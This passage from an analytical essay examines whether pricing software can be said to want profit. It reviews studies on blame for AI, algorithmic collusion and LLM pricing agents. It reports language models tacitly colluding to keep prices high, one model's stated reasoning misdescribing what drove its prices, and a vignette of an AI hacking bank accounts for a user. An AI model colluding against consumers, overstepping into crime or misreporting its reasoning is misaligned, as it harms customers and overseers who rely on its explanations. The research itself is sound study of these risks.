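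To find out how often commentators talk this way, Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of three indices from a CNBC business programme broadcast in the first half of 2000. They classed 569 as agent metaphors, 433 as object metaphors and 452 as plain statements. Agent metaphors were more common on days when the index rose, and object metaphors on days when it fell. The correlations with the day's gain were modest (0.27 for agent metaphors and −0.33 for object metaphors), but they had the same signs in 774 descriptions from the following winter, after the market had fallen. The most common verb was "fell" on days of steady decline and "jumped", followed by "climbed", on days of steady increase.

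Students showed the same tendency in a laboratory. Morris and colleagues gave them charts in which the falling days were near mirror images of the rising ones, and asked them to describe each day aloud. Coders who had not seen the charts rated the descriptions of rising days as more agent-like, at 2.71 on average against 1.49. Some of the students believed that a rise meant energy shortages in California, but they talked about it in much the same way, so wishful thinking doesn't explain the difference. Turning a chart upside down was enough to remove much of the apparent agency. (English may also simply have more action verbs for going up, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.)

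Their remaining experiment tested whether the wording affects forecasts. Students at Cornell saw six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling, as a chart or a table of numbers. Each student read commentary with agent metaphors, object metaphors or no metaphors, then forecast the next day's close on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). A group's average forecast after rising days, minus its average after falling days, shows how strongly the group expected the day's trend to continue.

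| Commentary | With a chart | With a table of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

When students saw a chart, agent metaphors roughly tripled their expectation that the trend would continue. Daily movements in an index are close to a random walk, in which today's direction doesn't help predict tomorrow's, so the students had no good reason to expect this.

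It is less clear that the students pictured the Nasdaq as an agent. They also guessed what the commentator expected, and once Morris and colleagues took those guesses into account, the wording had no separate effect on the students' own forecasts. Perhaps "climbed" just suggested that the commentator expected a further rise. Morris and colleagues reply that the wording should then have mattered as much with a table of numbers as with a chart. But for the students' own forecasts, the difference between charts and tables was small enough to be due to chance. The number of participants is also uncertain, because the paper reports 64 but its statistical tests imply just over 100.

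On either reading, the experiment is consistent with Dennett's view. Treating the index as an agent with a lasting goal yields the prediction that it will keep moving in the same direction, which has no value. By Dennett's test the index therefore has no such goal, which is surely right. The experiment should worry people who defend talk of wants by saying that it is useful. Agent metaphors probably felt useful to the students because they made the next day seem easier to forecast. Someone who thinks it useful to say that a pricing program wants profit should write down a prediction and then check it.

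Some agent metaphors may even help. Morris and colleagues mention that Benjamin Graham advised investors to imagine a manic-depressive salesman, Mr. Market, who offers shares at a different price every day. Mr. Market is as fictional as an index that fights its way upward, but imagining him discourages people from reading a purpose into each day's price.

### Whether blame moves to the machine

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center left all but 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians off the first list for Covid-19 vaccines. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts that the leadership apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs reading "We don't trust them". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

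Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents of this kind among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned about 8% to the AI and 35% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI blamed it more and the company less. However, the shares had to add up to 100%, so blaming the AI more meant blaming at least one other party less. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the shift.

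In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people read a story in which an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts, then rate the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, the average blame was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the method, it was 50 for the user and 74 for the AI.

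A shop that tells its software to maximise profit is like the second user, and could expect less blame than one that tells the software to keep prices in line with a rival's. Much of that reduction is fair, because the second user did not ask for a crime. But an owner who wanted the crime could also reduce their blame by deliberately not asking for it.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had either ignored the results of safety tests or never run them. When the AI had chosen the method, people held the developer about as causally responsible as the AI. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI. A shop that rents its pricing software might therefore receive less blame, both because the software chose the price and because people can also blame the vendor.

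Courts do not let jurors assign fault to software, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame people would have given it. They asked 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, to consider two accidents involving generative AI and divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% for deleting a business's data and saw no separate fault in the company that deployed it, which had not been directly involved. Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if that company's settings allowed it.

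Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had originally assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The juror now raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

How common this is depends on where the AI's share ought to go. One view is that the company should take all of it, as an employer takes on an employee's fault. By that standard, some of the AI's share wrongly went to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments (73%). If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the victim or the user received too much in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). No comparison group simply answered twice, so some of the changes may have happened because people reconsidered their first answers.

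People's habits of blame are a practical problem for principal attribution more than a philosophical one. They don't refute the view that owners should answer for their software, just as the film of the triangles doesn't refute Dennett. But a rule that software cannot be at fault does not by itself shift the fault to the owner. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full compensation from a company that deployed AI carelessly, even if a jury puts most of the blame on the user. That would not help when a jury blames the victim, because courts would still deduct the victim's share.

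Talk of wants probably doesn't cause much of this. In the same experiment, how much fault jurors assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much planning or feeling they saw in the AI systems they use every day (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither clearly different from zero). Joo found stronger correlations, perhaps because participants in that study rated the particular AI in each story.

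Petersen and Almor told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", which gave dangerous medical advice, and described it either as an agent that "made an error" or as a tool that produced a bad recommendation. The average responsibility ratings hardly differed. The company scored 72 out of 100 with the agent wording and 69 with the tool wording, and the AI scored about 50 with both. In a statistical model that allowed for experience with AI, the agent wording reduced the company's responsibility, especially among students with more experience. But only students with less experience held the AI more responsible, so the wording doesn't seem to have made the same people shift blame from the company to the AI.

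### Prices that nobody seems to have meant

Experiments on prices suggest that firms gain more when customers think the software wants nothing. In *Let your algorithm shine* (2023), Sungwoo Choi, Myungkeun Song and Jing Luo found that people who paid more than other customers reacted less badly if they learned that an algorithm had set the price. In one of the experiments, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *What really happens when tourists turn to algorithms for fair pricing?*, participants booked a hotel room by live chat and then discovered that the hotel was offering it for less. They minded less when the algorithm they had dealt with looked like a robot. When it looked like a woman called Sam, they reacted much as they did to a human manager called Sam. Choi's explanation is that people see less intention in an algorithm, unless it seems human.

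Nofar Duani, Alixandra Barasch and Vicki Morwitz obtained similar results for prices that depend on a customer's age or gender. According to USC Marshall School of Business' *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, people thought these prices were fairer when an algorithm set them, and saw the company's intentions as less exploitative. Yet a company that charges older customers more for insurance has presumably chosen to do so, whether a manager or a program works out the amount. People seem to have thought that a program couldn't want to exploit them, and inferred that the company was less inclined to. This error benefits the program's owner, and is the opposite of seeing wants in an index.

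Customers don't always give software this advantage. In *Exploring Consumer Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Developed vs. AI-Based Pricing Algorithms* (2025), 600 fans of English Premier League football rated prices from AI algorithms as less fair than prices from algorithms designed by people, partly because the AI seemed less transparent. The 14 international hotel chains that Choi's team studied did not seem to be using the excuse. All of them set prices with algorithms, but none told its customers, and about 72% of the managers expected that telling them would either not affect customers' satisfaction or reduce it.

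## Do learning algorithms aim at high prices or reach them by accident?

Sellers may keep prices far above the competitive level for years without anyone intending it. A learning program might charge a high price because its rival would respond to a cut and leave it worse off, or because it stopped experimenting before it found that a cut would raise its profit. Both explanations can fit the same price record, so economists have tried to tell them apart by interfering with the programs and observing the results.

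### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

A Q-learning program, like the learner in the two-shop example, sets prices from a table of estimated profits. At first the estimates are little more than guesses, so the program has to experiment. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the program chose a random price in period t with probability e^(−βt), where β = 0.000004. That probability fell to about two thirds after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

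Q-learning is slow because the program revises one entry at a time. Learning is also harder with two programs, because each faces a rival that is experimenting and changing its policy too. A single program in a stable environment will find the best policy under certain conditions, but no theorem guaranteed that two programs learning against each other would stop changing their policies.

The simulated sellers had slightly different products and a cost of 1 per unit, and chose among 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. A seller would earn 0.223 per period at the competitive price of about 1.47 and 0.338 at the monopoly price of about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and ended a session once neither program had changed its policy for 100,000 periods. The average collusion index, Δ, was between 70% and 90% depending on how fast the programs learned and how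 much they experimented. It was 85% in the main experiment with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period, then let both follow their learned policies again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Undercutting reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

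### Why retaliation matters

As the two-shop example showed, keeping a high price against a price-matcher pays only if next round's profit counts for at least 3/7 of this round's. That calculation assumed a one-round cut, but a permanent cut has the same threshold. The shop gains 3 once, then earns 6 instead of 10 in every later round, so it does better to keep its price high if

4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 3,

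which again means that δ is at least 3/7. If the rival never retaliates, no amount of patience makes the high price worthwhile, because undercutting earns 3 more in every round.

High prices may mean that a program is pursuing profit or that it is failing to get it. If a rival would not retaliate against a price cut, a program that keeps its price high is missing profit it could have earned. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

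| Experiment | Retaliation keeps prices high | The programs have missed a profitable cut |
|---|---|---|
| Force a price cut | No cut pays, even as part of a longer plan | Some cut, or series of cuts, pays |
| Make the programs impatient or remove their memory | Prices fall | Prices may stay high |
| Bring in a new rival | Retaliation can still make undercutting unprofitable | High prices may collapse |

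When Calvano and colleagues lowered the programs' patience, δ, from 0.95 to 0.35, Δ fell from over 80% to 16%. That is close to competition, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would produce a Δ of 12%. The drop is roughly what theory predicts, because in their market even the threat of returning to competitive prices forever deters undercutting only if δ is above about 0.4. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, also ended up only slightly above the competitive level. As δ fell below 0.35, however, Δ rose a little, which didn't fit the theory. The researchers think this happened because changing δ also changes how fast a program learns.

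### Price rises and longer plans

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same response to a forced price cut. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs. The researchers then stopped the programs from learning and tried other changes.

When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response to price rises. It looks odd as a way of keeping prices up, since nobody needs to deter a rival from charging more, but a cruder rule could explain it. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", a shop charges the high price if both shops charged the same price in the previous round, and the low price otherwise. In the two-shop example, a shop that undercuts a rival following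 this rule gains 3, then loses 4 in the next round while both prices are low, and then both prices go back up. The rule deters undercutting if δ is at least 3/4. With more than two prices, a similar rule would react to a rise as well as a cut, so the response to rises doesn't settle whether the programs aim at high prices.

A bigger problem for the retaliation explanation is that a well-planned series of price cuts can be profitable, even though retaliation deters a simple cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable policy against each program's fixed rival, allowing for every later response. It earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own policy. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that they trained with the original stopping rule. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average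 loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the figures are compatible because they read the earlier calculation as covering a single departure, after which the program returned to its usual policy.

The climb back to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each program has 15 prices to choose from, so there are only 225 combinations of last-round prices, and any two fixed policies must eventually start repeating themselves. In 89% of the trained pairs, every combination led to the same long-run prices. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. But pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices after 70% of forced cuts, compared with 99% for trained pairs, so a return is only about 1.4 times as likely with a trained pair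 as with a random one. Trained pairs did return faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14.

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices so that they could examine every possible policy. With 15 prices, the number of possible pairs of policies has 530 digits, but with two it is 256. They ran 1,000 simulations. In 41% of them both programs settled on win-stay, lose-shift, and in 2.4% both settled on a rule that punishes any cut forever. In 3.6% both always charged the competitive price. About 53% ended with policies that were not best responses to each other, though prices could still be high.

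They conclude that Q-learning does not systematically learn to collude, which is fair if "systematically" means most of the time. But both programs learned win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of cases, compared with the 0.4% (1 in 256) expected if they had picked policies at random. This is good evidence that learning favours retaliation in this small market. The most successful programs in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also learned win-stay, lose-shift.

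Newer learning methods may do better than Q-learning. At one typical setting, the Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues trained needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 48 years if each period lasts half an hour. Frick's neural networks can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or just under three years. In 36% of those simulations, learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable, though a rival might still have profited from the longer plans that beat the Q-learners. A neural-network program in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) lowered its price after a rival's cut and generally raised it after a rival's rise, which is much closer to how a human price-fixer would behave.

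### Collusion by mistake

High prices can also arise between programs that cannot retaliate. Suppose both shops use Q-learning with no memory and a δ of zero. Each table has two entries, one for the high price and one for the low price. During the early experiments, the shops happen to choose the same price most of the time, whether high or low. The entry for "high" ends up near 10 and the entry for "low" near 6, so both shops charge the high price.

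Now one shop tries the low price while the other stays high. It earns 13, and with a learning rate of 0.15 its entry for "low" rises to

0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × 13 = 7.05.

This is still below 10, so the shop goes back to the high price. "Low" would overtake "high" only after six experiments like this. If random prices become too rare before then, both shops may keep charging the high price indefinitely, even though each could earn more by undercutting and neither can punish the other.

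In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) analyse memoryless programs of this kind. If the programs keep experimenting at a constant rate, they do not settle on cooperation. If experimentation fades too quickly, they may never learn to compete. More thorough experimentation also reduced cooperation in simulations of a market where sellers had a one-period memory and chose quantities instead of prices. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about programs that operate batteries.

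The high prices here result from coincidence as well as a lack of experiments. The entry for "high" was too favorable because it came from rounds in which the rival also charged the high price. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes seeming collusion to simultaneous experiments like these, combined with programs being slow to revise their estimates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe a remedy that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested. After each round, a short-sighted program also updates the entries for prices it did not charge, using what it would have earned at those prices. In the example, whenever the rival charged the high price, the program would record 10 for "high" and 13 for "low", and it would soon start to undercut. In the simulations, the change brought prices down to the competitive level.

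Memoryless programs priced almost competitively in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, most likely because they were allowed to experiment for a very long time. That study shows that memory can raise prices even when programs experiment a lot. Abada and colleagues show that too little experimentation can also raise prices, even in programs without memory. Because every experiment costs an owner sales, owners will probably want few of them, so high prices reached by mistake may be more likely in practice than in the original experiment.

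### Sellers that ignore each other

Some pricing programs never use rivals' prices. Klein (2020), in *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, notes that pricing software often tracks only sellers of the identical product, not sellers of close substitutes. Such a program cannot retaliate against the sellers it doesn't track, but it may still reach the monopoly price.

An example with numbers from Wu and Zeevi shows how. Each of two sellers has no costs and sells

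2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price

units, plus random noise. The competitive price is about 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 2.08. A seller that ignores its rival fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. If the rival's price tends to rise by r whenever its own price rises by 1, sales appear to fall by only 1 − 0.4r. The seller underestimates how many customers a price rise costs, because the rival was raising its price at the same time. When r is the same for both sellers, they settle at a price of

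2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r).

With r = 0, this is the competitive price of 1.56. With r = 1, it is 2.08, the price a cartel would charge, even though the two sellers know nothing about each other.

Hansen, Misra and Pai found in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the long-run prices of such sellers depend on how informative their price experiments are. Prices are competitive when random noise swamps the experiments and reach the joint-monopoly level when the experiments are very informative.

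Wu and Zeevi are more sceptical, concluding that ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to collusion. When sellers keep making independent random price changes, the correlation disappears and prices converge to the competitive level. Prices also cluster around that level if experimentation fades at different rates for the two sellers. If it fades at the same rate, many outcomes are possible, and most in their simulations were above the competitive price. A seller that takes account of its rival's prices also earns more than one that doesn't, so each seller has a reason to stop ignoring the other.

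Prices can be high without threats even when one seller responds perfectly to the other. Natalie Collina and colleagues showed this in their proof about a seller that never reacts to its rival. The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated gives a modest example. Suppose one seller fixes its price at 1.55. The other's most profitable response is about 1.51, which is also above the competitive price of 1.47. The sellers then earn about 0.233 and 0.256 per period, compared with 0.223 each under competition. The responding seller is maximizing its profit against a rival that charges a high price, without colluding or making a mistake. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners end up charging the same high price in every situation, with no rewards or punishments.

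### What happens with a new rival

If a program had learned a general method of keeping prices up, some of it should carry over to a new opponent. Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, leaving learning on but stopping random experiments. Δ immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, and their price-based version of the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

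They also matched each program with a script that starts at a high price and switches permanently to the competitive price after any price cut. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut the script, ending a profitable arrangement. This shows that the programs had no general understanding of retaliation. It isn't good evidence about whether they were pursuing profit, because they were frozen and could not learn how the script worked. A person who wanted profit might also undercut an unfamiliar rival once.

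The recovery with learning switched on is more informative about goals. When the programs' usual prices became less profitable, the programs tried others until profits improved. This didn't require random experiments, because the entries for the old prices fell below those for other prices. A program like this responds when its usual price earns less than expected, but it can miss that another price would earn more. In the memoryless example above, suppose the profit from two high prices drops from 10 to 5. After ten rounds the entry for "high" falls below 6 and both shops switch to the low price. If the profit from undercutting instead rises from 13 to 20, neither shop will learn this unless it tries the low price.

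Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* bases a test for regulators on this blind spot. The tester retrains one program while its rival's policy stays fixed. The retrained program learns to exploit its rival if the two had been colluding, but not if they had been competing. That fits the 17.5% that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the programs were forgoing. The test may therefore detect behavior that isn't collusion in the strict sense, where punishment makes every kind of undercutting unprofitable.

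### Traders who hold back

The same distinction applies in financial markets. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can profit by buying it, but heavy buying pushes the price up and erodes the advantage. If several informed traders all buy cautiously, the price rises more slowly and they can make more money between them, just as sellers can by all charging high prices.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that reinforcement-learning traders learn to do this without any agreement or communication. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the two mechanisms they identify. In the first, traders hold back because others would punish them for trading aggressively. This works only when prices are not too efficient (do not already reflect most of what is known) and the informed traders' advantage is not too large. In the second, which they call "artificial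 stupidity", the programs all learn the same bias, which can persist even in efficient markets.

Suppose several programs each buy heavily on good information and lose money because of unrelated bad luck. Each may then rate aggressive trading as a poor strategy and rarely try it again. If only one program did this, its competitors would take the profit it gave up, but if they all do it, nobody takes the profit and their shared caution looks like a cartel. Individual errors tend to cancel out only if they are independent, which is less likely when firms use similar data or the same underlying model.

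Dou, Goldstein and Ji's distinction is helpful because it allows for different mechanisms in different markets. Collusive profits in a very efficient market are a reason to suspect that the traders share a bias, but in a less efficient market, the profits alone aren't enough to identify the mechanism.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Stations with competitors nearby earned higher margins after adopting, while stations with no local competitor did not. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted.

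This is important evidence that something like the simulated results can happen in a real market. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) warns that field studies can confuse collusive strategies with better pricing models that firms introduce at the same time. Better pricing models are a less convincing explanation for the German pattern, because a better model of demand should also have helped a station that adopted alone or had no competitor.

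But the study doesn't show why margins rose. The same pattern would appear if the two stations' programs retaliated against each other, if both stopped experimenting too soon, or if neither responded to the other's prices but their prices happened to move together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data record only what one particular group of algorithms did, not what they would have done under other conditions. It is also unclear how closely the stations' software resembled the simulated programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is especially common in commercial pricing.

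An investigator would need copies of the programs and a simulated petrol market to run them in to tell these explanations apart. They could then force prices up and down, calculate whether a series of cuts would be profitable, change the weight given to future profits, and swap in a different competitor. Courts and regulators can't do this with a human manager, but Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies could demand the code and test it.

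### Profit, high prices and mistaken beliefs

A program that retaliates may be directed at high prices only as a means to profit, so retaliation does not show that it wants high prices for their own sake. Nor does reaching high prices by mistake show that a program wants nothing, since it is possible to want something and be wrong about how to get it, just as a shopkeeper who wrongly believes that a lower price would lose money still wants money.

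Dennett judges descriptions by how well they predict. When retaliation works, "it wants long-run profit and expects its rival to answer a cut" predicts the high price, the response to undercutting and the switch to a lower price if the rival stops responding. When the program reaches the high price by mistake, an observer could say that it wants profit but falsely believes that the high price earns most. Dennett's rules allow this because they credit an agent only with truths it has been able to learn, and the program stopped trying the low price. But for a table with two entries, "it charges the price with the higher entry" predicts the same behaviour with less effort. The intentional description is more useful for the large tables in the 15-price market, though it also gets more wrong there, since a rational profit-seeker would have found some of the profitable cuts.

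A dispositionalist who uses the adaptation test would say that a program that keeps learning and experimenting aims at profit, no matter how its prices became high. A program that learns without experimenting has about half of the disposition, because it responds to losses but not to missed opportunities. Schwitzgebel's in-between cases seem a good model for this. A program that has stopped learning fails the test, even if it learned to retaliate earlier.

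den Boer and colleagues would rather avoid talk of temptation and deterrence, and simply ask whether each policy is a best response to the other. That question is clearer and someone with the code can answer it. It still measures the policy against a goal, namely the profit that the designer told the program to maximise, so it can show how well the program serves that goal but not whose goal it is.

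On the principal-attribution view, the owners wanted profit in all these cases and usually had no view about how the program would get it. High prices that result from a mistake may still reveal more about the owners than high prices that result from retaliation. Abada and colleagues found that more sophisticated programs consistently earned more than Q-learning when they competed with it. In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning lost to the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried. The high prices also depended on both firms using the same algorithm with the same settings and starting at the same moment, which the researchers think would probably take an explicit agreement. A firm that keeps an inferior program may not know that a better one exists. But if its managers reject a better program because they know it would earn more at first and then bring prices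 down, the managers themselves are trying to keep prices high.

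## Language models that set prices and explain why

The Q-learning programs keep tables of estimated profits but give no reasons for their prices. A language model can write a paragraph about its aims before it names a price, but a stated aim is good evidence of a want only if it helps to produce the price and fits what the model does when circumstances change. People sometimes give reasons that played no part in what they did, and language models have learned from an enormous amount of text how people justify prices.

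### Two sellers with written instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 competed as sellers for 300 periods. Each received its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. Neither received the formula for demand, and they could communicate only through prices. GPT-4 keeps no memory between requests, so each seller also wrote plans and insights for itself to read in the next period.

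The researchers always told the model that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit. They then added one of two endings to the instructions, both of which encouraged the model to explore. The "profit" ending repeated the goal and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting" ending allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more.

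Across 21 runs each, both endings led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting ending, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and average profits imply a collusion index of about 0.55. The profit ending led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and total profits close to the maximum. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment using the profit ending and a newer model, GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the collusion index was about 0.43.

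The undercutting ending gave GPT-4 no new information. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, the model answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either ending. The extra wording seems to have changed what the model focused on, and an owner could have written either version while wanting the same thing. Wording also affected profits in auctions. Bidders whose instructions mentioned that lower winning bids mean higher profits made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for those whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

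### Whether the worry about price wars raises prices

The sellers' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war. Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of these came from sellers with the profit ending, which also charged more. That is only a correlation, so Fish and colleagues tested whether writing about avoiding price wars affected the price. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average.

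They had also erased the seller's insights, which alone might have changed the price. But when they erased the insights and inserted a plan to undercut, the price fell by 0.038. The erasure was the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.077 must come from the inserted sentences. This is good evidence that what the model writes in its plan affects what it charges. It is weaker evidence that the model has a settled aim of its own, because it followed whichever plan it found in its notes, including one the researchers had put there.

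The worry may also have been exaggerated. If a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, a seller with the profit ending charged only about 0.01 less in the next, and one with the undercutting ending about 0.002 less. These are averages over ordinary price movements, so they could miss a harsh response to a large cut. The Q-learners in the same market cut their prices far more sharply after a rival undercut them. When the two kinds of language-model seller faced each other, the one with the undercutting ending charged less and earned more, so a high price is weak evidence that a seller is good at making profit.

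In another variation, the models were told that profit sooner is always preferable to profit later. Impatient sellers should compete harder, yet the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the plans were 1.8 times as likely to include concerns about price wars. This is weak evidence that the models failed to follow the owner's aim, because the instruction was vague. Anyone who discounts the future even slightly prefers profit sooner, and a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 can still do well by keeping prices high.

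### How far words match conduct

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared models' stated intentions with their actions. They ran nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of them in markets with three, for 300 rounds each. The instructions began "You are the pricing manager of a firm" and asked the model to reason step by step before choosing a price.

The researchers classed the reasoning in each round as cooperative, competitive or neutral by looking for certain words. They classed the price as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was clearly above it, and neutral otherwise. A divergence score then compared the mix of intentions stated in the reasoning with the mix shown by the prices over the whole run. The score is 0 if the two mixes were the same and 1 if they did not overlap at all.

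| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Divergence of stated and shown intent, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.33 |
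| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.35 |

A negative index means the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. The ranking is more reliable than the exact values. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 with one version of the instructions, which should be impossible because no pair of sellers can average more than the monopoly profit. The paper's benchmark profits are also lower than those Calvano and colleagues calculated for the same market.

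The two Claude models, made by Anthropic, had the closest match between what they said and what they did, and both kept prices above the competitive level. Someone who read Sonnet's reasoning could have learned that it meant to cooperate. The match was worst for the models that competed destructively, so there is no sign here that the models keeping prices high were hiding what they were doing.

The score is crude, though. It compares totals, not individual rounds, so a seller that wrote cooperatively in the first half and acted cooperatively only in the second could still score a perfect 0. Two sellers that both hold the monopoly price also count as neutral, since neither is above the other. A low score shows that a model's general tone fits its general conduct, but not that a particular reason produced a particular price.

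Lee and Park also checked whether the influences a model mentioned were the ones that statistically predicted prices. GPT-5 did best, scoring 0.94 out of 1 with two sellers, while Sonnet scored 0.68. In one run with three Sonnet sellers, each discussed both of its rivals, but the price data showed only one of the six possible influences between firms. Lee and Park conclude that Sonnet misdescribed what governed its prices. They may be right, but in a typical run Sonnet settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds, and if prices hardly move, the data cannot show how a seller would respond to a cut. That response matters most to a dispositionalist. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners, would be a better check.

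A language model's general assurance about its conduct is weaker evidence than its plan for the next price. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no.

### How fragile the high prices are

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of patience more sharply by writing a discount factor into each seller's instructions. Patient sellers had a factor of 0.95. Impatient sellers had a factor of 0, so only the current period's profit counted for them. The main experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, and the researchers repeated some of them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

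| Two sellers | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Both patient, but only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both patient, with an instruction to avoid collusion | not tested | 1.04 |

DeepSeek did roughly what economic theory predicts for sellers that pursue the goal in their instructions. Patient sellers kept prices high, impatient ones charged the competitive price, and differences in patience or information brought prices down. Assuming that it wanted whatever profit its owner told it to want would have helped predict its behaviour.

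It would have been a poor guide to GPT-5-mini. The demand formula implies that two sellers charging 2.31 earn about 0.24 each per period, hardly more than the 0.22 they would earn under competition and well below the 0.34 they would earn at the monopoly price. The impatient sellers did even worse. They charged 1.05 and earned about 0.02 each, and either could have more than tripled its profit in the same period by raising its own price to about 1.33. GPT-5-mini moved its price in the direction the instructions suggested, but so far that it defeated their purpose.

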